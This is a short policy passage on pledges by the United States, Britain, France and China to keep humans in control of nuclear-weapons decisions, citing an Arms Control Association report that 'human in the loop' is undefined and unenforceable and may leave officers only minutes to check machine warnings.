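The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that there is no agreed definition of a "human in the loop" and no way to hold states to the principle. A government could claim to follow it while giving an officer only a few minutes to check a machine's warning.
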